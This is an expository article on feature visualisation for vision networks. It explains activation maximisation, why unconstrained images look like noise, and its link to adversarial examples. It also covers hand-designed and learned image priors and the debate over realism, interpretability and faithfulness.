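# Perceptual realism as a test of feature visualisations: human judgement and learned metrics

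## Feature visualisation and why unconstrained images look like noise

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what a part of a vision network responds to. A researcher picks the part, and a program synthesises an image that makes it respond strongly. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat pictures while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at certain orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) treats feature visualisation as the same search for preferred stimuli, except that a program can calculate the stimulus.

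A vision network takes in an image as a list of numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, so a picture 224 pixels square becomes 150,528 numbers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. In a convolutional network, the kind that most of this literature studies, the weights form small filters that slide across the image, and each filter produces a map of responses. For many of the networks below, training meant adjusting the weights to make the outputs match the labels on about 1.3 million photographs from a collection called ImageNet.

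A unit is whichever part of the network the researcher wants to visualise: a single neuron, a channel (one filter's whole map), a class output such as "bell pepper", or a learned direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. For any image x, the unit's activation is a number s(x). Researchers often collect the photographs with the highest activations, but if one of these shows a bird on a branch, they cannot tell from the picture alone whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. A synthetic image should, in principle, contain only what raises the activation.

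### Activation maximisation

The search for such an image has a compact statement:

x* = argmax s(x)

Here "argmax" means the image x at which s is largest. No program can check every image, so it climbs. It starts from random noise and repeats the update

x(t+1) = x(t) + α · ∂s/∂x(t)

where α is a small step size. In one step, the program first runs the current image through the network and reads off s. It then uses backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, to compute the gradient: for each of the 150,528 numbers, how fast s would rise if that number alone went up slightly. Suppose the gradient is 0.3 for the red value of one pixel and −0.1 for the green value of its neighbour, and α is 0.05. The program adds 0.015 to the first and subtracts 0.005 from the second, and these two changes together should raise s by about 0.005. Every other number in the image moves by the same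 rule at the same time. The weights stay frozen throughout.

Without constraints, this procedure mostly fails. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report that it produces a kind of optical illusion for networks, an image full of high-frequency patterns (fine variation from one pixel to the next) that excite the unit but don't look like anything recognisable. Carefully tuning the step size did not prevent this.

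### Where the noise comes from

Unconstrained images look like noise partly because they have so many dimensions. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs. If every input changes by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the activation rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. If ε is one brightness level out of 255, each weight has size 0.01, and there are 150,528 inputs, the activation rises by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift it by about 0.015. A change too small to notice can therefore change a unit's activation substantially if it follows the right direction, which the gradient provides. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough, because engineers choose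 near-linear components to make training easier.

A second gap comes from training, which does little to constrain how a classifier responds to images unlike the photographs it learned from. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used gradient ascent to produce mostly unrecognisable images that an ImageNet classifier assigned to a class with 99.99% confidence. Their leading hypothesis is that a classifier learns only to separate classes, so it divides the whole space of possible images among them. The region it assigns to "lion" may be far larger than the small part that photographs of lions occupy.

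Their retraining experiments give this mixed support. They evolved fooling images by mutation and selection, added 9,000 of them to ImageNet as an extra class, and retrained the network. Its median confidence in newly evolved images was 11.7%, down from 88.1% before retraining. On a small network for handwritten digits, retraining did not help, even after 15 rounds. The evolved ImageNet images had stripes, symmetries and repeated motifs rather than static, and they fooled the original classifier much more reliably than images evolved pixel by pixel, whose median confidence was 21.59%. Removing fine-grained noise therefore does not guarantee a recognisable picture.

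Gradient ascent favours fine grain, and this seems to have a lot to do with how networks shrink their maps. A strided convolution moves its filter two or more pixels at a time, and pooling replaces a block of values with a summary such as the maximum. Both leave a grid in the gradient during backpropagation. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give a small example in which a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves two pixels at a time over a 16 × 16 image of ones. Each pixel meets only one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is the filter tiled across the image. One step of gradient ascent adds that pattern to the image. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes a more extreme case, a 1 × 1 filter with a stride of two, as in the widely used ResNet50 network. Only a quarter of the positions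 receive any gradient through that layer.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured high-frequency power in the gradient across the layers of a ResNet50 and found that it jumped at each max-pooling operation. The trend was similar in an untrained copy, which had learned nothing about images, so this part of the noise cannot be evidence of what a unit detects. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly changed the result. The study measured gradients, however, not finished visualisations. Olah and colleagues, who had already linked the patterns to strides and pooling, said they did not fully understand why the patterns form.

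### The link with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a real image with a small change chosen to make a network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs imperceptibly so that a classifier labelled them all "ostrich". Their tests on handwritten digits show how much the direction of the change matters. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

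Unconstrained feature visualisation uses much the same optimisation as an adversarial attack, but from a different starting point. Starting from a photograph produces an adversarial example, while starting from noise produces what Nguyen and colleagues call a rubbish example in their survey. In either case, an adversarial visualisation is an image that strongly excites a unit through patterns that people cannot interpret and natural images rarely contain. Interpretability is a matter of degree, however. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people, given a choice of labels, guessed the computer's label well above chance for most of the adversarial images tested.

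Whether to suppress these patterns depends partly on whether they are junk, which is a harder question. One line of work suggests that they can arise without training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step usually flips the output of a convolutional network with random weights. For typical inputs, the step is about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of input values. The proof covers two-class networks of fixed depth with smooth nonlinearities.

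Another line of work attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and a ResNet18 that suggest superposition is at least one cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes it as a sufficient but not necessary cause.

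In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) took ordinary training images, chose a new class for each at random, added a tiny perturbation that made a standard classifier output that class, and relabelled the image to match. Every label now looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images still classified unmodified test photographs with good accuracy. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the classes in natural images, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. Part of what looks like noise in a visualisation may likewise be patterns that a unit uses when it processes ordinary images. However, the perturbed images stayed very close to real photographs, while an unconstrained visualisation may be far from any photograph. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some adversarial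 examples contain no such features.

### Adding a regulariser

In practice nearly everyone constrains the search. The general form is

x* = argmax [s(x) − λR(x)]

The regulariser R is a function that gives high values to images the researcher wants to avoid, and λ sets how much activation is traded for a lower value of R. Each step now follows the gradient of s minus λ times the gradient of R. If λ is zero the noise returns, and if it is very large the search minimises R regardless of the unit's activation. R may be as simple as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, or it may involve a network trained on photographs. The formula is still in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies it to the summed activation of several neurons, and *SALVE* (2025) uses similar penalties to visualise learned directions.

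*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula's solution is the peak of a probability distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) acts as a prior, which describes how plausible each image is before the unit has any influence. Leaving out R treats television static and a photograph of a dog as equally plausible. Simple choices of R are crude priors. For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels is zero for a flat grey square, even though the square looks nothing like a photograph. The finished image also reflects both the unit and R, and Nguyen and colleagues warn in their survey that a powerful prior can make it unclear which of the two produced a visible feature.

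### Realism, interpretability and faithfulness

A regularised image usually looks better, and "better" can mean three things. Perceptual realism is how much the image looks like a natural image to people. Human interpretability is how well people can tell from the image what the unit responds to. Faithfulness is how well the image reflects what drives the unit on ordinary inputs.

Suppose a unit responds to basket weave in ordinary photographs. A synthetic street scene might be realistic enough to pass for a photograph, yet excite the unit only through a faint pixel pattern spread over the whole picture. Viewers would learn nothing from it about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs or to any other images. A crude cartoon of bold black and white stripes might also excite the unit. The cartoon is interpretable, because viewers would rightly conclude that such stripes excite the unit,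 but it looks nothing like a photograph, and ordinary photographs hardly ever contain such stripes. Finally, a grey field of oblique flecks might look like dirt on a lens to a person and still be faithful, because it reproduces exactly the statistics that basket photographs share and the unit detects.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes images optimised to activate the face-selective area in a model of brain responses. Across several restarts, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives a case where unrealistic colours were useful. They trained a network on photographs with the colour channels swapped, as a software bug might do, and the visualisations had the same wrong colours. A score that rewarded natural colour would have penalised these images for the colours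 that revealed the swap.

The meanings of "faithful" and "interpretable" vary between papers. Zhou and colleagues call a set of images faithful if it consists mainly of inputs that produce strong activation, so even pure noise can count as faithful. They measure interpretability by how close the images are to the distribution of natural images, but they note that interpretability is not the same as visual realism.

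### Who should judge, and whether realism is the right target

Perceptual realism is about how images look to people, so human judgement seems to be the definitive test. But people are slow, and a researcher may have thousands of units to visualise, so scoring the images with a trained network is appealing. Automatic scores come in three kinds. Set-level scores, such as Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compare the overall statistics of many visualisations with those of many photographs. Pairwise scores, such as LPIPS or DreamSim, estimate how different two images would look to a person. Single-image scores rate how natural or well-formed an image looks without comparing it to a reference.

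FID, LPIPS and DreamSim all rely on the features of trained networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that distance inside a network is a flawed stand-in for perceptual distance if two images that people cannot tell apart can land in completely different classes. This is a greater concern for visualisation than for most uses, because an optimiser given such a score as its R could exploit the score's blind spots just as it exploits the unit's.

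The deeper disagreement is over whether to aim for realism at all. Olah and colleagues want to know how models work in real life, and think this requires getting past adversarial patterns. Ilyas and colleagues reply, in effect, that priors on explanations hide features the model uses, and that making explanations both readable and faithful requires changing how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues favour a natural-image prior but concede that it may miss evidence that is unnatural but relevant to the model.

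Realism cannot be the only goal, because a real photograph would always score highest, and we would again have to separate the bird from its branch. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) raise the doubt in *Don't trust your eyes* that one can infer very little about a function's values elsewhere from where it peaks, however natural the image at the peak looks. No regulariser removes this doubt by itself.

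## The 2017 Distill method: priors designed by hand and judged by eye

*Feature Visualization*, published in the online journal Distill in November 2017, is the standard example of making these images with simple hand-written rules. It examines GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and an appendix shows a visualisation of every channel. Most of the rules were already a few years old. The article sorted them by strength and changed how the optimiser moves through the space of possible images.

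The first paper on activation maximisation, in 2009, used hardly any regularisation. By 2015 researchers were combining several rules. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) used four. One shrank every pixel value slightly at each step, so that a few extreme pixels could not dominate, and another blurred the image. The other two reset pixels to a neutral value, one if they were faint and the other if they contributed little to the activation. Without these two, the background fills with weak patterns that each raise the activation a little.

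### Total variation and blurring

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used it to reconstruct photographs from a network's internal activations, and *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) applies it to activation maximisation as well. For a single row of pixels the formula is

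TV(x) = Σ |x(i+1) − x(i)|^β

where β is usually 1. In a full image, each term combines the horizontal and the vertical difference at one pixel. Four rows of eight pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, give these values:

| Row of pixels | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge: 0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smooth ramp: 0 to 1 in seven equal steps | 1 | 1/7 |
| Regular stripes: 0,1,0,1,0,1,0,1 | 7 | 7 |
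| Static: 0,1,1,0,1,0,0,1 | 5 | 5 |

The penalty for the stripes is seven times the penalty for the edge, and higher than the penalty for the static. (A random row of eight black and white pixels scores 3.5 on average.) Total variation removes noise, but it penalises regular fine texture at least as heavily. If a unit detects a tight weave, its visualisation will probably show the weave coarser or fainter than in the photographs that excite the unit.

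With β at 1, the edge and the ramp receive the same penalty, because only the total change counts. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the optimiser then concentrated the changes into isolated spikes at the positions that a subsampling layer uses. Raising β to 2 reduces the ramp's penalty to a seventh of the edge's, which removed the spikes but left the picture washed out. Values below 1 match the edges in natural images better but make the spikes worse, so a more realistic prior can make the picture look less realistic.

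With blurring, the program replaces the image with a slightly blurred copy every step or every few steps, without using an explicit penalty. An image can be described as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the picture once to fine ones that alternate at every pixel. A blur hardly weakens the broad waves but nearly erases the fine ones. Suppose the gradient adds 0.1 to the strength of every wave at each step, and the blur then keeps 99% of a broad wave and 50% of a fine one. The broad wave grows towards a strength of 9.9, while the fine wave levels off at 0.1.

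Olah and colleagues point out that blurring is equivalent to penalising each wave in the image according to its frequency. Sharp edges need high-frequency waves, so blurring softens real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges better, though they call the improvement slight.

### Jitter, rotation and scaling

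With transformation robustness, the program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step and computes the gradient for the altered copy. The resulting image has to excite the unit at many slightly different positions, angles and sizes.

The striped row shows why this suppresses noise. Shifting it by one pixel turns 0,1,0,1 into 1,0,1,0, swapping black and white. If the stripes excite a unit only at one exact alignment, the gradient strengthens them after some shifts and weakens them after others, and over many steps the changes roughly cancel. An eye forty pixels wide hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, so successive gradients reinforce it. The article's comparison images use a one-pixel shift, a 5-degree rotation or an enlargement by a factor of 1.1. Even small transformations like these seemed very effective, especially when combined with a penalty on high frequencies.

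This rule suppresses texture less than total variation does. A fine weave can survive if the unit responds to it at any alignment. The rule removes patterns that depend on exact placement, including much of the unwanted grid pattern that strides and pooling leave in the gradient. But it may also remove some of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found, which help a network classify ordinary photographs.

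### Optimising in a decorrelated Fourier basis

The article's own notes describe the next technique as probably its biggest technical contribution. The program adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up the image (its Fourier coefficients) rather than the pixels. It first rescales these coefficients so that all frequencies have equal energy. Every possible image can still be described this way, and only the sizes of the program's steps change.

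Let c be the strength of one wave in the image, and write c = k·z, where k is the wave's typical strength in photographs and z is the number that the program adjusts. The gradient for z is k times the gradient for c, and any change in z is multiplied by k again when it reaches the image. One step of gradient ascent therefore changes the wave by

Δc = α · k² · ∂s/∂c

Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs. If k is 1 for a broad wave and 0.01 for a fine one, the same gradient moves the broad wave 10,000 times as far. The article's images used the Adam optimiser, which evens out the steps between coordinates, so the ratio would be nearer 100. Red, green and blue also tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the program measures this correlation in the training set and adjusts combinations of colours that vary independently.

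Engineers call such a change of coordinates preconditioning. It does not move the peaks of s(x), but there are many local peaks, and the coordinates affect which one the search climbs. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether it also acts as a regulariser. The images kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that the search was slow and had not reached a peak. But preconditioning still seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns when every other regulariser was switched off. The answer matters little for the published images, because the search stopped after 2,560 steps, which left little time for a wave that grows a hundred times more slowly than the others to appear.

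Preconditioning may have a better justification than the appearance of its images. In the network Yosinski and colleagues studied, the five first-layer edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five with the highest. They tentatively suggested that later layers compensate with larger weights on the fine filters, and that these weights exaggerate fine detail in the gradient. If so, preconditioning partly corrects this exaggeration. A later method, MACO, goes further and fixes the strength of every wave in advance.

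The full recipe combines preconditioning with transformations. At each step the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding.

### From adversarial images to photographs

Olah and colleagues place these methods on a spectrum according to how strongly they constrain the image. With no regularisation, the search produces adversarial images. Frequency penalties, such as total variation and blurring, constrain the image a little. Transformation robustness constrains it somewhat more, and learned priors, which use a network trained on photographs to guide the search, constrain it more still. At the far end, the researcher searches a dataset for the photographs that excite the unit most instead of synthesising an image. Weakly constrained images have less connection with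 how the network behaves in real use, while strongly constrained images look realistic but carry a risk of "misleading correlations".

*Feature Visualization* bases its case for synthesis on those correlations, arguing that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." Its examples are four units from one layer of GoogLeNet. The photographs that excite the first unit suggest baseballs, but its synthetic image suggests stripes. For the other three, the photographs suggest animal faces, clouds and buildings, while the synthetic images suggest snouts, fluffiness and sky. As with the bird and its branch, photographs alone may not show which of the two matters. The optimiser starts from noise, so if a round white ball doesn't raise the activation, maximising s(x) won't add one. Neither will a smoothness penalty, because it contains no information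 about which objects occur together.

Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel that supports the argument. The nine photographs that activated it most all suggested that it detected dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket in another picture. The synthetic images partly showed flowers, which none of the nine photographs contained.

Synthetic images can also mislead, because each shows only one way of exciting the unit. One GoogLeNet unit produced an image with eyes and downward curves, as if it detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then added a diversity term, which rewards differences within a set of images. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The diversity term can also introduce unrelated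 details, such as eyes. In practice, they used photographs to check what the synthetic images suggested, which supports a weaker claim for synthesis than the argument about causes implies. Later experiments tested how much viewers learn from such images.

Hand-designed rules also leave the overall layout of the image almost unconstrained. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) describe images with unnatural colours and several ostrich heads without bodies. They explain that each gradient step both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new fragments, with nothing to separate the two effects. They noticed that heavy smoothing produced a single blurry object in the middle, so they started from that image and then refined the centre more than the edges. This greatly reduced the repetition, but it also built in the tendency of ImageNet photographers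 to put one object in the centre.

The repetition may not be an error. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask whether a network whose "bell pepper" image contains scattered pieces learned the whole pepper or only its shiny green skin. If it learned only the skin, the pieces accurately show what it learned, and a rule that turned them into one good-looking pepper would hide this. But the pieces could also be a product of the optimisation, since adding another patch of skin is easier than coordinating changes across the whole image.

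### How the researchers judged success

*Feature Visualization* compares techniques by showing a row of images for each, at intervals from step 1 to step 2,048. It uses no score and no panel of viewers. Olah and colleagues warn that differences in settings make fair comparisons hard, then write that the results of preconditioning "seem a lot better".

Appearance also influenced the choice of what to maximise. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Olah and colleagues preferred to maximise the logit because, in their experience, it gave images of better visual quality. The usual explanation is that the program can raise a probability by reducing the evidence for other classes, without adding anything that belongs to the chosen one. But an image made by maximising a logit may look good and still fail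 to show what is distinctive about the unit. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that an image with a high logit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the unit for "impala", a similar antelope, as well.

Earlier work used the same kind of judgement. Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of settings, looked at them and chose four complementary combinations. For the "gorilla" unit, some of the four give pictures full of fine detail, while others give only sparse outlines. Yosinski and colleagues report that people can guess the class from a set of such images in nearly every case, but this was their own impression and they already knew the answers. The 2019 survey compares seven methods and favours a learned prior that all three of its authors had helped to develop. It describes this preference as "a subjective judgement" and calls for rigorous ways of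 evaluating visualisations.

Looking at an image is a reasonable way to check it for static, but it is much less useful for judging whether the image faithfully shows what the unit responds to, because the viewer has no independent knowledge of that.

### The objection that researchers tuned the methods for intelligibility

Crook (2021) bases an objection on this informality in *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization*, an essay written for the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems. The essay describes optimisation at two levels. The program adjusts pixels to raise an activation, while the researchers adjust the program and keep a change only if the new images make more sense to them. Crook concludes that the researchers have implicitly optimised the whole procedure for human intelligibility.

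Crook compares this to a psychologist who tries one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. Such exploration is legitimate, but it cannot confirm a hypothesis. Likewise, researchers who have selected a method because its images are intelligible cannot use those images to show that networks learn intelligible features. Crook adds that nobody had conclusively shown that networks make no use of high-frequency patterns in natural images, so researchers should not assume that removing these patterns loses no information that networks use.

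Yosinski and colleagues designed their clipping rules to leave only the main object visible. In one of their four chosen combinations, a rule resets 90% of the pixels to neutral, even though the gradient at most of those pixels was not zero. A viewer who sees a gorilla's outline on a plain background might think that the unit ignores backgrounds, when the rule removed them.

The best reply is that rules this simple could not produce a picture of a gorilla on their own. Total variation and jitter contain no information about fur, snouts or wheels. If a researcher applies the same settings to every unit, and one unit produces stripes while another produces snouts, the difference has to come from the network. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) similarly describes total variation as a weak prior that is "relatively unbiased". Yosinski and colleagues found beetles in their images with coherent structure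 more than 100 pixels across. None of their rules relates pixels that far apart, so they inferred that the network had learned more about the shape of a beetle than it needed to tell beetles from other classes. Preconditioning is even easier to defend, because it does not move the peaks of the activation. A visualisation can also lead to predictions that turn out to be wrong, as the first guess about dogs' heads did.

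This reply answers the charge that the researchers invented the content, but not the charge that they left things out. A procedure can show stripes correctly and still suppress a fine pattern that activates the same unit just as much. The defence of preconditioning is also weaker than it sounds, because the search stops long before it reaches a peak. A clear image of fur is therefore good evidence that a unit responds to fur, but poor evidence that it responds only to fur. Crook reaches a similar conclusion, calling exploratory work a necessary first step and suggesting that such images reveal the most intelligible facet of what a unit does.

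### The same recipe in 2025

Researchers still use these rules with little change. *SALVE*, from December 2025, visualises learned directions in a ResNet-18 network by maximising

φ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

where φ(x) is the activation of the chosen direction. The middle term is an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme pixels. The last is total variation with β at 1. At every step the program also pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by 8, and scales and rotates it at random, much as the 2017 recipe does.

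The image for one direction develops from noise into circular shapes and then into something with the texture of a golf ball. The judgement that it shows a golf ball is again made by eye. But in *SALVE*, Vegard Flovik also includes a check that does not depend on how the image looks. Flovik edited the network's weights to strengthen the golf-ball direction, then showed it a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball. The network's answer changed from "church" to "golf ball".

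## Image generators and robust classifiers as regularisers

Unlike total variation or jitter, a network trained on photographs contains a lot of information about what they show. Researchers have used such networks to supply the prior in two ways. One is to search only among the images that a generator network produces. The other is to change how the network under study is trained, so that its own gradients look meaningful and the search needs no R. Most of the founding results date from 2016 to 2019, and researchers still build on both approaches.

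### Searching the code of a generator

An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, let the optimiser adjust the code instead of the pixels:

y* = argmax [s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

Here G(y) is the picture that the generator makes from code y, s is the activation of the unit, ‖y‖ is the length of the code, and λ is 0.005. At each step the program runs the code through the generator and the resulting picture through the network under study. It then backpropagates through both networks, keeping their weights frozen, to find how s would change with each number in the code. The code has 4,096 numbers and the picture about 150,000, so the generator cannot produce the vast majority of possible images, including nearly all static.

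The optimiser can still find codes unlike any that a photograph would produce. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each number in the code varies across real photographs and clipped it to between zero and three standard deviations. This crude rule improved the images substantially.

The codes come from fc6, the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. Each number in a fully connected layer depends on the whole image, and codes from such a layer produced coherent objects. Codes from convolutional layers instead produced pictures full of repeated fragments, much like the ostrich heads that hand-designed rules produce. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because a convolutional code describes each small area separately, so it does not determine whether the picture contains one robin or four.

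They describe the results as looking almost real, and they again judged by eye. They tried random combinations of settings and kept the ones that gave the best pictures. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so they could not have used activation to choose the settings. Crook's objection that researchers tune such methods for intelligibility is more serious here than for total variation, because this prior contains a lot of information about objects.

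### How Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the generator

The generator came from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. They fed a photograph x into CaffeNet, recorded the code y at one layer, and trained G to rebuild x from y. For one photograph, training lowers the loss

L = λ₁‖G(y) − x‖² + λ₂‖C(G(y)) − C(x)‖² − λ₃ log D(G(y))

The λ₁ term compares pixels, and by itself it favours blurry images. Suppose that, given the code, a row of four pixels is equally likely to be 0,0,1,1 or 0,1,1,1. If the generator outputs either of these rows, its squared error is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. If it outputs the blurred row 0,0.5,1,1, the error is always 0.25.

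The λ₂ term compares features extracted by a comparator network C, usually CaffeNet up to its fifth convolutional layer. Moving an edge by one pixel hardly changes those features, so the generator can draw a sharp edge in slightly the wrong place without increasing this term much. But many unnatural images have the same features as any given photograph, so without a further constraint the generator adds fine-grained noise. Unconstrained visualisations contain such noise for much the same reason.

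The last term is adversarial in that it sets G against D, a discriminator network trained alongside it to tell generated pictures from photographs. This sense differs from the one in "adversarial examples". D(G(y)) is the probability D assigns to the generated picture being real, and G lowers its loss by making pictures that D cannot tell from photographs. The weights were 2 × 10⁻⁶ for pixels, 0.01 for features and 100 for the adversarial term. The adversarial term does not necessarily dominate, because the other two are sums over many positions and are much larger before weighting.

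Dosovitskiy and Brox removed terms from their loss to see what each did. The pixel term alone gave smooth, blurry reconstructions. Adding only the discriminator term made them sharp, but the objects no longer matched those in the original photograph. The pixel and feature terms without the discriminator term gave noisy pictures. Leaving out the pixel term changed little, except that training became more sensitive to its settings.

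They named this family of losses DeePSiM, for deep perceptual similarity metrics. It was an early use of network features in place of a human judgement of likeness, which LPIPS later fitted to people's actual answers. Their own measurements show how badly a simple number can do this job. They expressed errors as a percentage of the average distance between two unrelated test images:

| Reconstruction from fc6 | Pixel error | Feature error |
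|---|---|---|
| Pixel loss alone | 46% | 79% |
| Pixel search with a simple prior (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 80% | 19% |
| Full DeePSiM loss | 55% | 48% |

Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the full loss produced clearly the best-looking images, even though it had neither the lowest pixel error nor the lowest feature error. The images with the lowest pixel error were blurry, and those with the lowest feature error did not look much like photographs.

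### Which details come from the generator?

The main argument for synthesis was that it could separate what a unit responds to from what merely appears alongside it, such as a bird from the branch it sits on. A generator can reintroduce these associations. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a synthetic image for a lawn-mower unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. That is a good argument when the prior is total variation, which cannot add grass, but it is weaker when the prior has learned from ImageNet, where mowers presumably tend to stand on grass. The codes that produce a mower may also produce grass, whether or not the grass raises the activation.

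The attribution problem is that the finished image depends on two networks, but the viewer wants to learn about only one of them. To test this directly, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes (the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a copy of each with altered photographs). For one network they cut the altered photographs into quarters and joined these in random order. For another they swapped the colour channels, as in the example from the 2019 survey, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They then used the same generator to visualise the units for normal and altered classes. Units for normal classes often gave coherent objects in realistic colours, while those for altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network.

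So the generator can draw unnatural things when the unit responds to them, and it doesn't simply make everything look like a normal photograph. Nguyen and colleagues also take the coherent objects as evidence that classifiers learn global structure, and not only textures and parts as earlier work had suggested. The experiment is weaker evidence for this claim, because a network trained to tell whole dogs from cut-up dogs has to learn how the parts of a dog fit together, and an ordinary classifier is not trained on that task. If the arrangement of the parts doesn't affect the ordinary classifier's "dog" unit, nothing in the search counteracts the arrangement that the generator tends to produce. The test covers features that affect a unit's response, but the attribution problem is worst for features that don't.

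The generator was also trained to invert one particular network, CaffeNet. Its images were best when CaffeNet was also the network under study, worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for a ResNet with 50 layers. The ResNet is a more accurate classifier than CaffeNet, so its worse images are little evidence that it learned less about objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its architecture differs more from CaffeNet's, or that gradients deteriorate as they pass through so many layers. In either case, a researcher who compared two networks by their images could mistake a poor fit with the generator for a difference in what the networks had learned. The generator also drew human and animal faces badly, so the absence of a face from an image is weak evidence that a unit does not respond to faces.

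The prior transferred to other training data. Although the generator was trained only on ImageNet, it produced good images for an AlexNet (nearly the same architecture as CaffeNet) trained to recognise 205 types of place. Photographs suggested that one hidden unit in such a network responded to television screens, and the synthetic images also showed people on television.

### Stronger generators, stronger habits

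Neuroscientists adopted the same generators because the method needs only a number to maximise. In *XDream* (2020), that number can be the spike count of a neuron in an animal's visual cortex. A living neuron supplies no gradient, so the search tries different codes and keeps those that score higher.

*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) compares the old DeePSiM generator with BigGAN, a later one that produces convincing pictures of objects. BigGAN had an FID of 10 against ImageNet and DeePSiM had 197, where lower means closer to photographs. DeePSiM's pictures looked almost real in 2016 but now count as abstract textures. BigGAN would be the obvious choice by FID alone, but DeePSiM was much more faithful when the researchers used both generators to reproduce randomly chosen photographs. BigGAN tended to produce something object-like whatever the target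 was. This is a serious defect for feature visualisation, because a unit that responds to a texture might still yield a picture of an object.

In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the 2016 work but no longer search for each image. They describe photographs with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and train a small network to compress these descriptions into codes. Training groups codes with high activation around one centre and codes with low activation around another. To visualise a unit or a brain region, they move a photograph's code towards the high-activation centre and use a diffusion model to generate an image from the result.

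Across seven brain regions, their images had FIDs between 137 and 178, compared with 189 to 256 for an earlier method called BrainACTIV. In three of the seven regions, however, the more realistic images raised the predicted activation less. For the fusiform face area, the rise was 0.891, compared with 0.976 for BrainACTIV, although the FID was 154 rather than 256. These activations are a model's predictions, not brain recordings, but they suggest that a better FID does not always mean a better visualisation.

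### Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes

The other approach puts the prior into the network under study. In adversarial training, the program takes each training photograph, searches for the small change that most increases the classifier's error, and updates the weights using the changed photograph. Formally, it looks for weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

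where y is now the correct label, L is the loss, δ is the change and ε limits its size. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set ε to 1 for one set of ImageNet classifiers, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image 224 pixels square, that is less than one brightness level out of 255 for each number.

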